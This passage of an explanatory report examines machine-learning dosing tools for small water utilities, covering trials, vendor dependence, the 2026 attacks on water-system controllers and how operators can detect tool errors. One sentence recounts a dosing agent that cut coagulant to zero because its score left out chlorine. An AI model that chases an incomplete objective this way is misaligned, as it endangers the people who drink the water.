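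The estimated sensor readings need more caution. The team based them partly on the relationship between salt and nitrate in the water. If that relationship changed while the nitrate sensor was out of action, the estimate could look normal while the water exceeded the nitrate limit, and nobody could taste the difference. The team still listed automatic fault detection, which might catch such a case, as a next step.

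### A dosing model tested on old records in Brazil

The Brazilian study addressed poor data, a problem most small plants share. In *Hybrid machine learning model for disinfectant dosing in small-scale water treatment*, Sato, Belo and colleagues (2025) used records from a plant in Brazabrantes, Goiás, that treats up to 14 litres of stream water a second. The records ran from October 2022 to July 2024 and had many gaps. To fill them, the team split each series of readings into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and used these to estimate the missing values. This raised the number of records from about 599,000 to 909,000, so roughly a third of the final data set is estimated.

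The team then fitted several models to predict the plant's chlorine and fluoride doses, and compared the predictions with recorded doses from two separate periods, one in the rainy season and one at the start of the dry season. The best chlorine model accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the dose, but the dose mostly follows the flow of water through the plant, and an engineer could program a PLC in an afternoon to set it that way. The correlation between flow and dose in the records (0.89) implies that flow alone accounts for about 79 percent of the variation.

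Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. On the April 2024 data, tuning the chlorine model reduced its average error from 0.14 to 0.08 milligrams per litre. But the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, rose from 0.27 to 0.40, against an average dose of only 1.45. The tuned model was closer most of the time but further off on a few occasions, which may be worse for a disinfectant.

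All these figures measure agreement with what the plant did in the past. The model never dosed any water, and Sato and colleagues left live operation to future research. Yet in their abstract they describe the model as "producing" monthly reductions of about 450 grams of trihalomethanes and 800 grams of haloacetic acids, two groups of harmful compounds that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. They calculated these reductions by assuming that the average chlorine dose would fall from 1.45 to 1.20 milligrams per litre and that the by-products would fall in proportion, starting from a trihalomethane level equal to the legal limit. A model fitted to reproduce the old doses should keep the average near 1.45, so the assumed drop is hard to explain.

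Sato and colleagues estimated that the system would save $35,028 a year and cost $6,700, paying for itself in 2.3 months. Of those savings, $142 would come from chemicals and $7,887 from avoided fines, although the plant's chlorine readings were already within the recommended range more than 99 percent of the time. The remaining $26,998 is labour, equal to one full-time operator's pay, which the team expected to save through less overtime and standby duty. Chemical savings alone would take 47 years to cover the system's cost. The financial case therefore depends on operators, who would notice a bad dose, spending fewer hours at the plant.

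Of the three studies, this one is the easiest for an outsider to check, because Sato and colleagues published their data and code. They also chose models light enough to run on a cheap single-board computer. They acknowledged that only about a fifth of Brazilian treatment plants keep records good enough to train such a model, and that theirs would not transfer directly to plants that use wells.

### What an acceptance rate can show

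Developers of advisory tools, who have mostly worked with larger plants, can also count how often operators follow a recommendation. A rate above 70 percent seems to show that people who know the plant trust the tool.

Operators can reach a 72 percent acceptance rate in very different ways. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound. A careful operator who tests each one might accept 72 of the sound ones and none of the bad ones. Another, who accepts whatever looks familiar, might accept 52 of the sound ones and all 20 bad ones. Both accept 72 percent, but only the first is overseeing the tool. An operator who has no time to check the recommendations and accepts them all would have a rate of 100 percent.

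A tool can also achieve a high rate without any skill, because on most days the right dose is close to yesterday's. If a river has 30 difficult days a year, a tool that repeated the previous dose could be acceptable on the other 335, or 92 percent of the time, but useless whenever the operator needed help. A model fitted to the operators' past doses also recommends what they would have done anyway, so their agreement is not evidence that the dose was right.

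To measure accuracy, the developers would have to compare the recommended dose with an independent measurement, such as a jar test that the operator completes before seeing the recommendation. To measure oversight, they would have to report the share of bad recommendations that operators rejected. Operators of a closed-loop system don't accept or reject individual recommendations, so the nearest equivalent is a log of every override, with the reason for it and what happened to the water afterwards.

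### Failure tests and outside experts

A useful failure test can be simple. With the treated water going to waste, someone could freeze the turbidity reading at a normal value, disconnect the server or enter a wrong limit, then time how long it takes for a person to notice and for the plant to return to a safe dose. Drayton Valley's miniature plant was well suited to such tests. The faults that Liu described were found by accident during research, and the published accounts of the main plant mention no faults.

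Finding those faults also took people a small utility does not employ. Liu thanked a dozen collaborators on the water project besides the two Whites. By 2023 Amii had a second team of four, including a research scientist and a project manager, working on data from the main plant. In California, researchers from three institutions built the models and managed the units remotely. Brazabrantes belongs to the network of Saneago, a company that runs many plants across Goiás, and the study's lead author had a Saneago address. All three sites had small plants, but each had more technical help than a town whose only technical employee also reads the meters.

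The developers in Alberta always meant their system to reach remote communities. CIFAR's *Artificial intelligence AI provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water* (2021), from the Canadian organisation that funds some of the researchers, presented the miniature plant and its control system as something other remote communities could copy. But Drayton Valley is about 130 kilometres from Edmonton, where the university and the company are based. A trial in a town without a research group nearby, run by its usual staff through every season for at least a full year, would be a much better test of whether other communities could copy the system.

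## What does the utility depend on when a vendor hosts and supports the tool?

Unlike the plants in the trials, a town that buys a finished product has no researchers to call on, so the dose in its water depends partly on the vendor's servers and support staff. If the tool only advises operators, an overnight failure could leave them without a useful second opinion. If it controls the chlorine pump, the same failure could leave the pump running at the wrong speed.

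### From the chlorine probe to the pump

EPA's *Investing in Intelligent Technology* (2024), a guide for wastewater utilities, treats machine learning as a layer added on top of other equipment. Sensors come first, then telemetry, which sends their readings from remote sites automatically, then SCADA and automatic control. When a vendor hosts the tool, the machine learning runs in a distant data centre and connects to the utility's other equipment over the internet.

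Suppose the imagined town of 1,500 subscribes to a tool that recommends a chlorine setpoint. The probe reads 0.6 milligrams per litre. The PLC passes the reading to a gateway, a small box with a cellular modem that sends data out of the plant. The vendor's servers store the reading with the flow and temperature. The model predicts how much chlorine the water will lose on its way to the last house and calculates a setpoint of 0.9. The operator sees the setpoint on a web page called the dashboard and types it into the SCADA system. The PLC then speeds up the feed pump. In closed-loop mode, the setpoint would travel back through the gateway to the PLC without anyone typing it.

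One plausible division of ownership and control looks like this:

| Step | Owner | Who can see inside | Who can change it | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Utility | Operator | Operator, by cleaning or calibrating it | The model works from a missing or wrong reading |
| Gateway | Vendor or utility | Vendor or installer | Vendor or installer | No readings leave and no commands arrive |
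| Cloud storage | Vendor, or a company it rents from | Vendor | Vendor | The operator loses any history not also kept at the plant |
| Model | Vendor | Vendor's engineers, and only partly | Vendor | No new recommendations |
| Dashboard | Vendor | Operator sees the result but not the calculation | Vendor | The operator sets the dose without advice |
| PLC | Utility | Whoever has the program and can read it | Whoever has the password | Someone has to run the pump by hand |

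The utility owns both ends of the chain, but it may have little control over the PLC. Small utilities often pay a contractor to program their PLCs. If the contractor keeps the only copy of the program and the only password, the utility cannot change or restore its own controller.

A lost connection does little harm in advisory mode, as long as the dashboard shows the age of its last recommendation. In closed-loop mode, if the tool sends the PLC a setpoint, the PLC keeps correcting the chlorine level towards the last setpoint it received, which is probably safe for some hours. If the tool instead sets the speed of the feed pump directly, the pump may keep running at the last speed. A speed that gives 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the town's usual flow gives 4 if one of the two wells switches off and the flow halves. Engineers can guard against this with a timer in the PLC that returns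 the pump to its old fixed rule if no message arrives for, say, ten minutes.

The software can run on site. At Drayton Valley it runs on servers in the plant, so a cut internet cable need not stop the dosing. But someone has to maintain those servers, and the town would still depend on the vendor for repairs and new versions. EPA notes that some simpler equipment can use radio or cellular signals, while more complex technology needs reliable internet, which rural utilities may lack.

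Federal officials now advise utilities to prepare for a long interruption. In May 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, a programme of non-binding planning advice for essential services. According to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, owners should assume that in a crisis their telephone lines, internet service and vendors may all be unreliable. A plant that could run for a month without its hosted tool would fulfil the purpose of this advice, whether it lost the tool to an attack, an ice storm or an unpaid bill.

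### Staying with a vendor and leaving one

A town that buys a pump pays most of the cost at the start, but it pays for hosted software every year. Hatler's *The Digital Transformation of Small Utilities* lists the continuing costs as updates, technical support, licences or subscriptions, and data storage. Hatler, a consultant who helps young technology companies reach the market, favours this kind of spending, which gives the list of costs some weight.

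Public money is easier to get for the equipment than for these bills. The Clean Water State Revolving Fund, a federal programme that lends to wastewater utilities through the states, can pay for the hardware that connects a plant to the internet but not for the monthly internet service. EPA counted 179 projects between 2013 and 2023 in which the fund paid for SCADA, telemetry, automatic meters or similar equipment. About 82 were in communities of 10,000 people or fewer, which have to cover the running costs from their rates.

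At a simple plant, chemical savings are unlikely to cover a subscription. The imagined town uses 2.5 pounds of chlorine a day, or about 913 pounds a year. Even at $5 a pound, a tool that saved the 13 percent RL Core reports for Drayton Valley would save the town about $590 a year. A vendor that charges more has to justify the price by reducing violations or saving the operator time, both of which are harder to measure.

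The vendor can raise the price later, once the tool holds several years of the plant's history and leaving has become expensive. Ten sensors that each report once a minute produce 5.3 million readings a year, about five times as many rows as an Excel sheet can hold. If the vendor returns these readings as printed charts, or in a file that labels the chlorine probe only as "AI_07", another vendor will struggle to fit a new model to them. The new vendor may then have to collect fresh data through every season, or start with a model from another town.

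Along with the readings, a log of what the tool recommended, what the operator did and the resulting water quality would help the town judge its current vendor and would help the next one. The fitted model will almost certainly stay with the company that built it.

Drayton Valley could change suppliers gradually because its parallel membranes let it run ISL's and RLCore's agents side by side. A town with a single chlorine pump would have to run the new tool in advisory mode while the old tool or the operator set the dose.

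A change of ownership can change the vendor's interests even if the software stays the same. USALCO, which sells coagulant, now owns Decision Blue. A plant's dosing history would show USALCO how much coagulant the plant buys and when it needs more. Whether USALCO may use the history this way depends on its contract with each plant.

The table below compares invented contract terms. The terms on the right cost the vendor more, and a town of 1,500 may not be able to get them on its own. Hatler suggests that large utilities or industry associations could buy on behalf of many small utilities, which would give the small utilities more bargaining power and a lower price.

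| Subject | Terms that tie the utility to the vendor | Terms that let it leave |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The utility owns its sensor readings | It also owns the logs of recommendations and overrides, and can download everything at any time, with units and sensor names |
| Updates | The vendor may change the service whenever it likes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice, explains the change and keeps the old version running for a season |
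| Sale of the vendor | The contract passes to the buyer | The utility may leave without a penalty, and the buyer may not use its records for other business |
| End of service | Access stops on the last day | Access to the data lasts another 90 days, and the vendor removes its equipment and accounts and restores the PLC program |

These promises protect the town much less if the vendor goes bankrupt. The servers may shut down within days, and the town would then have to go to court to get its data. A monthly download to a drive in the town hall is better protection than a right to receive the data later. The town should also open the file now and then to check that someone other than the vendor can read it.

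### Retraining and silent updates

A vendor can replace a hosted model for all its customers in one night, and nothing at the plant will look different. A PLC program, by contrast, stays the same until somebody loads a new one. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for Waco, Texas, explains in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) that changing industrial controllers is slow. The manufacturer has to certify the change, and the plant may have to shut down while someone installs it.

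Vendors have good reasons to retrain, since retraining can correct model drift and records from other plants may improve the model. But suppose that readings which produced a setpoint of 0.9 in January produce 0.8 in March. The operator sees only that the recommendation has fallen. The water may have changed, a sensor may have drifted, or the vendor may have retrained the model on data from forty other towns. If the vendor does not announce the change, the operator could waste a morning checking a working probe, or assume that the lower setpoint reflects a real change in the water.

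With a version number on the dashboard, the operator would know which of these to look into first. The operator could also save the readings from twenty mornings, including a hot spell, a cold spell and the day a main burst. Before each update, the vendor would run the old and new versions on those readings and send the operator both sets of recommendations. This would take the vendor a few minutes, and the operator would need no knowledge of machine learning to notice if the new version recommended half the old dose on the hottest day.

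The check does not work for a model that learns continuously, like the one that forecast best in Alberta, because such a model has no fixed versions. A town may therefore have to choose between the more accurate tool and the one it can test. If it chooses the more accurate tool, it will have to rely on hard limits in the PLC and on regularly recording what the model recommends for the same twenty mornings.

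Some customers also need the vendor's staff to explain the output. The coaching that comes with Decision Blue may help a new operator more than the software does, but the quality of the coaching can change when a coach leaves, even if the model stays the same.

### Help from a distance

Remote support lets someone outside the plant watch its readings and, if the connection allows, change its settings. That person may be a vendor's technician, a contract operator at home or an employee of a regional centre that serves many towns. They can follow tank levels, alarms, pump running hours and weeks of chlorine readings. They may also be able to restart a pump, change a setpoint or load a new PLC program. They cannot smell a chlorine leak, hear a worn bearing, clean a probe or take a sample from a kitchen tap.

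Remote support gives a town with one operator a second person to ask, even at night, and some cover during holidays. It also reduces driving. In 2020, Globe, Arizona, used money from the federal loan programme to replace the SCADA system at its wastewater plant, which serves more than 7,000 customers. EPA reports that the city's staff now make fewer field visits and manual checks, though it does not say how many fewer. Globe did this with ordinary monitoring, without machine learning, so a town that mainly wants fewer trips may not need a machine-learning tool.

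A technician who watches fifty plants sees more failures in a year than an operator at one plant sees in ten. But the technician then learns what the operator would otherwise have learned. Suppose a town's chlorine level drops every August because warm water uses up chlorine faster. An operator working alone has to find out why, and will remember it the next summer. With remote support, the technician may raise the setpoint before the operator notices the drop. After five summers, the explanation is in the vendor's support records, and when the operator retires, the successor has to call the vendor to learn it.

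The vendor can slow this loss of knowledge if the technician explains the problem and lets the operator make the change. The town should also keep a log of each remote change and the reason for it. Both habits make support calls longer, and the vendor may charge for the extra time. Hatler proposes that larger utilities provide remote monitoring, data storage and technical support to their small neighbours. The plant's own staff would still lose the knowledge, but it would be held by a nearby public body that knows the local water and does not sell software.

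Some operators decide against remote connections altogether. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who has worked in the field for 28 years and professes to love technology, deliberately left them out of the wastewater system. Huston told McLaughlin that keeping such technology updated and secure would take too much time, money and expertise. Events in Minnesota that summer made the decision look sensible.

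### Aliquippa and the attacks of 2026

In November 2023, attackers took over a Unitronics programmable logic controller (PLC) belonging to the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The PLC was at a remote booster station that maintains water pressure for two townships, according to SecureWorld (2023). McLaughlin recalls that the attackers made the equipment display anti-Israel messages. *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (CISA, 2023) reports that the authority immediately disconnected the system and switched to manual operation, and that there was no known risk to the drinking water or its supply. A few days later, CISA (2023) and its partner agencies attributed attacks on Unitronics PLCs in several industries to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

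The attackers were looking for an Israeli-made controller, and Aliquippa had one. A small utility can therefore become a target because of a brand its contractor chose years earlier. The mayor of Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, similarly told McLaughlin in 2026 that the attackers wanted vulnerable technology, not Braham in particular.

Cyberattacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, Vicens reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* (2026). In Braham, one of the cities affected, the operator arrived on Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump was not working. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to save water while a storage tank supplied them. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. State officials then told the city that other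 systems had also been attacked.

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI in which attackers locked operators out of controllers reachable from the internet. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) added that some utilities had issued boil-water notices and that some had to run their systems by hand for a sustained period.

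CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted in July (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)). That is fewer than one in a thousand of the country's systems, and attackers did not disrupt all of them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, said the attacks reached at least 12 states. Its *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* blames very weak defences and credits manual control and stored water with preventing severe effects such as flooding, although the FBI and EPA did record flooding. CSIS considered Iran the likely culprit, but the US government had not confirmed this when CSIS wrote.

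Officials found that vendors and contractors had sometimes created the exposure in the July attacks, though they did not connect the attacks with any machine-learning tool. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who succeeded at one customer could succeed at another. CISA warned that even utilities with good security might have no record of the affected modems. A hosted tool also needs a connection, and a town that has lost track of an old modem may forget the gateway that a vendor installed for a trial.

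Neither alert mentioned AI. The first detailed warning about AI and water controllers came on 19 August, in NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It described attackers who were using AI to write software for breaking into these PLCs, another widely used make. The agencies named water and wastewater among the six most targeted sectors and judged that the attackers were probably still exploring and preparing for later disruption. They also judged that AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to develop such an attack.

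The agencies also cautioned that owners "may not realize" they are exposed when an outside company has remote access to their controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports a stronger claim by the industrial security specialist Brian Proctor, that the agencies had acknowledged that most users do not know, but the agencies gave no such proportion. Proctor's other point, that writing an attack used to take expertise and now mainly takes time, is better founded.

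On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against several critical sectors around the world since at least October. The passage quoted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) mentions government and law enforcement but not water. The FBI aimed its advice particularly at organisations with cloud services and systems that suppliers can access, a description that fits a utility with a hosted tool.

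The main change for a small utility is that obscurity protects it less. Attackers once needed days of skilled work to study an unusual controller, so they had little reason to target a town of 1,500. If software can do most of that work, the town becomes worth attacking, especially when hundreds of other towns have the same equipment.

### Whether the vendor would secure it better

Many small utilities could not protect such a system well on their own. In AWWA's 2026 survey, nearly a quarter of small systems reported little or no ability to put cybersecurity practices in place, according to Smart Cities Dive. AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025) states that a quarter had reported limited ability the year before. The two descriptions differ, so the figures cannot show whether anything improved. Both figures are also self-reported, and people who know little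 about security may not see what their utility lacks.

Inspection results are worse. *Understanding the Cybersecurity Risks Flooding the Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, cites EPA's finding that nearly 70 percent of the water utilities federal officials inspected in 2024 violated basic cybersecurity standards. Inspectors may not have chosen those utilities at random, so the share among all utilities could be lower or higher.

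A competent vendor has advantages over a small utility because it can employ security staff, install updates the day they are released, keep backups in several places and watch for intruders at night. If it spreads the cost of one specialist over two hundred customers, each pays little. A server under a part-time operator's desk may go years without an update. Utilities that run their own software are therefore not necessarily safer, and a town that turns down a hosted service should be able to say who will maintain the alternative.

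These figures show that small utilities have weak security, but they don't prove that vendors have good security. Shared hosting also means that one failure can affect many utilities at once. Suppose fifty towns each run their own system, and each has a 4 percent chance of a serious intrusion in a year. On average, two towns a year will have one. If all fifty move to a vendor with a 1 percent chance, each town's risk falls to a quarter of what it was, but an intrusion at the vendor could reach all fifty on the same day. The state can send someone to help two towns but probably not fifty, and Minnesota had to deal with more than 30 in two days.

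The hosting and the connection are also separate risks. A vendor may protect its data centre well and still leave a badly protected modem at the pump house. In July the weak point was the controller on the modem, so better cloud security would not have helped.

Cutting the connection also has drawbacks. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, notes that isolated systems can miss security updates, that outsiders can see less of what is happening in them, and that many utilities cannot feasibly isolate every site completely. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* notes that many utilities already rely on outside services.

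A town that only wants recommendations from the tool can use a one-way gateway, which is physically built to let readings out of the plant and nothing back in. The five agencies recommend these devices, where appropriate, for sending plant records to other systems. With a gateway, an intruder at the vendor could show the operator a false recommendation but could not control the pump. The town would have to give up closed-loop dosing and remote repairs over that link, and the operator would have to enter every change by hand.

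Small utilities may also get security help through companies they already use. Project Franklin, which sends volunteer security experts to rural water utilities, is starting a Water Watch Center that will work through managed service providers, firms that manage other organisations' computers. McLaughlin reports that the project's partners are also working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to defend water controllers in real time. If a town accepted both a dosing tool and one of these agents, two outside systems would be acting on its plant, and its operator would need to know which of them had just changed a setting.

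## Can an operator tell when the tool is wrong?

An operator can often tell when the tool is wrong, but rarely from the tool's own dashboard, where a dose calculated from a false reading looks the same as one calculated from a true reading. To find the error, the operator has to compare the recommendation with a measurement the tool did not use. Small plants already have most of the equipment for such checks, but a part-time operator may not have time to do them.

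### Four kinds of error

| What goes wrong | Example | Independent check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | A dirty chlorine probe reads too high | Hand sample, second sensor or mass balance | Two probes in the same water can foul together |
| Model drift | A new well changes the water | Regular jar tests, compared with the tool's doses over months | One test proves little |
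| Conditions absent from the training data | The river turns muddy in February | Jar test before accepting the dose | The river may change faster than the operator can test |
| A goal that omits something | The tool saves coagulant but leaves organic matter in the water | Measuring something the tool does not try to improve | The operator has to guess what the vendor left out |

Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* that chlorine sensors often become unreliable and need frequent calibration. The simplest routine check on a sensor is a hand sample. The operator fills a vial, adds a reagent that turns pink if chlorine is present, and compares the result with the reading on the screen. A second probe can check the first continuously, but when the two disagree, the operator still needs a hand sample to find out which is right.

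Software can do some of this checking. Liu (2016), who is not the Liu of the Drayton Valley thesis, tested a method that compares an instrument's reading with the value a model expects. It detected measurement errors better than the usual alarm, which goes off only when a reading leaves its normal range and so would miss a chlorine probe stuck at a normal value such as 0.8. For pipe networks, *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) describes predicting each sensor's reading from all the others, which even very simple models can do. At a plant with four or five sensors, such a model has few other readings to work from.

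A mass balance compares the amount of a chemical that went into the water with the amount that should have. If the screen implies that the pump added 2.5 pounds of chlorine yesterday, the chlorine tank should be 2.5 pounds lighter. A water plant can make this check with a scale and a flow meter. *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for underground carbon storage, where a prediction that breaks a conservation law should raise an alarm.

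Model drift is harder to notice because each day's recommendation still looks reasonable. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists its usual causes in process plants: ageing sensors, maintenance, and changes in the raw material or the way the process is controlled. Correcting the model can take hours or days of new sampling, laboratory work and retraining, and its biased estimates continue to affect control and alarms in the meantime.

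An alarm tool may become less accurate without any outward sign. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to changes in a system's normal behaviour among the problems that limit machine-learning anomaly detectors in industrial plants. After such a change, a tool could miss more real faults while raising false alarms at its usual rate, and an operator who judged it by its false alarms would not notice the difference.

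An operator can check a dosing tool for drift by recording in a notebook each week the gap between the tool's recommended dose and the jar test result. Tools fitted to past doses tend to recommend slightly more than the jar test does, because operators add a safety margin. While nothing has changed, the gap is as likely to fall below its usual median as above it, so the chance of eight weeks in a row below is 1 in 256. A run like that is a good reason to call the vendor, even if no single week looked odd.

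Conditions missing from the training data cause more abrupt errors. *Machine learning in wastewater treatment* (2024) describes unpredictable behaviour outside the training data as a common problem, and *Pathway-driven assessment of wastewater contamination in drinking water systems* reports that contamination models often perform worse in real operation than under controlled conditions. The vendor can supply a list of the highest and lowest values in the training records, which the operator can tape beside the screen. The operator can use it to recognise a record flood, but not a new combination of values that are each within range. For example, a river plant's records may include muddy water in summer and clear, cold water in winter, but no muddy water near freezing. If a February thaw muddied the river, turbidity and temperature would each be within range, but the model would still be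 extrapolating.

The jar test is the right check here, but it has limits. Jakovljevic, Barbeau and Charlin (2024) call it the standard way to choose a coagulant dose, but it takes time and needs a person, so it cannot run continuously. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* adds that it is prone to human error. On a stormy day, the operator may have to choose between a slow test and a fast model that was not trained on data from such water.

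An omitted goal can get past all of these checks on sensors and data. At Drayton Valley, the first agent cut the coagulant to zero because its score left out chlorine. The filtered water was clear, so a second turbidity meter would not have revealed the problem. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* describes how dosing by experience typically ignores how fast the plant stirs the water, which wastes coagulant and energy. A model trained on those doses would also ignore stirring speed. An operator has a fair chance of spotting such omissions by asking the vendor to list everything the tool is designed to improve and every limit it must stay within.

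### A chlorine analyser that reads 0.7 too high

A town uses a controller to hold its chlorine at a displayed 0.8 milligrams per litre. The analyser that measures the chlorine starts to read 0.7 too high, so the controller reduces the chlorine feed until the display returns to 0.8, which leaves 0.1 in the water. The operator sees the expected number and can't tell from the display that anything is wrong. A machine-learning tool is no safer here than an ordinary programmable logic controller unless its other data conflict with the analyser's reading.

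In the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, section 141.72 of the drinking water rules, *Filtration and Disinfection*, prohibits chlorine in water entering the pipe network from staying below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Section 141.74, *Analytical and monitoring requirements*, normally requires plants to monitor that chlorine continuously, but those serving 3,300 people or fewer may take one to four hand samples a day instead. Both sections cover only surface water and groundwater that surface water directly influences, so they don't apply to many small systems with wells.

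If the town uses the analyser only to control the pump and relies on hand samples for its official record, the next hand sample will show the error. The table shows how long that could take if the analyser fails just after a sample.

| People served | Hand samples a day | Longest wait if evenly spaced | Longest wait if all fall within an eight-hour shift | Chance that the error lasts over four hours* |
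|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 1 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 83% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 2 | 12 hours | 16 hours | 67% |
| 1,001 to 2,500 | 3 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 50% |
| 2,501 to 3,300 | 4 | 6 hours | 16 hours | 33% |

*For evenly spaced samples and an analyser that fails at a random time.

Even four evenly spaced samples a day can miss a breach of the four-hour limit. Few small plants have anyone there at midnight to space the samples evenly, though the state may review the intervals. If the last sample is at 4 p.m. and the next is at 8 a.m., taking a third or fourth sample during the shift doesn't shorten the 16-hour gap overnight. Once a hand sample shows less than 0.2, the operator must take another every four hours until the level recovers.

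The error could last longest at a plant that also uses the analyser for its official record, as plants serving more than 3,300 people generally must. Operators there don't have to take daily hand samples at the plant outlet, but they must calibrate the analyser against a hand sample at least every five days or follow another state-approved procedure. If the analyser failed just after a calibration, the error could go unnoticed for up to five days. In that time, a plant supplying 150,000 gallons a day would send out 750,000 gallons of poorly disinfected water while its records showed a steady chlorine reading of 0.8. Some unfiltered plants have an automatic valve that stops the supply when chlorine falls below 0.2, but the valve would stay open if it took its reading from the same analyser.

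Chlorine takes much longer to disinfect water at 0.1 milligrams per litre than at 0.8. Under the regulations, inactivating 99.9 percent of *Giardia*, a waterborne parasite, in water at 10°C and pH 7 takes about two and a quarter hours at 0.8 milligrams per litre and more than 17 hours at 0.1. Filters remove some of the parasites first, so a filtered plant depends less on the chlorine.

An analyser that reads too low does less harm than one that reads too high. If the display shows 0.8 and the reading is 0.7 too low, the water contains 1.5, well under the federal maximum of 4.0 given in J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024). A slow error is also easier to catch than a sudden one. A probe that drifts by 0.05 a week takes 14 weeks to be 0.7 out, and an operator who records the difference between each hand sample and the screen will see the trend long before then.

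A mass balance would also find the sudden error. Suppose the plant normally doses 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre and the water uses up 1.2 of it. To leave only 0.1, the controller has to cut the dose to 1.3, which lowers daily chlorine use from 2.5 pounds to 1.6. An operator who weighs the chlorine tank each morning would see that use had fallen by a third. But a vendor promises a reduction of that size, so in a monthly summary the error would look like the tool working as promised.

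### 350 false alarms a year

Alarms, like checks, take up an operator's time. In an illustrative example, a tool examines the plant's readings every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year. It raises a false alarm on 1 percent of these examinations, and the operator takes 20 minutes to rule out each one. The plant has two real events a year, and the tool detects both.

The tool then raises about 350 false alarms a year, which take about 117 hours. An operator who works ten hours a week, or 520 hours a year, would spend over a fifth of that time on them. Only 2 of the 352 alarms are real.

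| False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Hours spent on them | Share of the operator's year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350 | 117 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 12 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.2% | 36% |

A vendor could truthfully call the tool in the first row 99 percent accurate. But a tool that never raised an alarm would score above 99.99 percent, because it would be wrong only twice a year. A buyer would learn more by asking how many false alarms the tool raises a month at a plant like its own, and how many real events it missed there.

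The 15-minute interval is realistic. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) proposes checking for anomalies at this interval in its most intensive set-up, but only for plants with high-quality monitoring, spare computing capacity and an independent safety check. The 1 percent figure is also plausible. Li and colleagues simulated arsenic contamination in two pipe networks while some chlorine sensors read 2 percent too low. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried but still produced between 122 and 266 false positives in each simulated six-month period, which they thought were probably caused by the sensor errors.

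In practice, false alarms would come in clusters, which would reduce the work of checking them. A dirty probe might set off forty alarms in a night, and one cleaning would stop them all. Checking an alarm from home might take two minutes instead of twenty, which would bring the yearly total down to 12 hours. The vendor can also set the tool to raise an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row. This filters out brief glitches but delays warnings, and it doesn't stop false alarms from a dirty probe, which keeps giving suspicious readings until someone cleans it.

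### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, both known from aviation and monitoring work. In the first, people act on a machine's wrong advice, and in the second, they overlook problems it failed to flag. The faulty analyser can lead to the second, because the operator sees a normal reading and has no prompt to take a sample.

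No published experiment seems to have tested automation bias in water operators. The closest evidence comes from *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), which asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to deal with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. Another had these plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

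The group with AI reacted and recovered faster in the two simpler faults, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply. In the hardest fault, an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms, the group acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any other measure. This is the fault that most resembles a storm at a water plant. With 21 people left in each group for the analysis, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also did not test what people do when the AI gives bad advice.

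Experiments that do include bad advice come from other fields, and people in them both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI disagreed with a person's first choice, people switched to its answer in about a third of the cases where it was wrong and ignored it in about half of those where it was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

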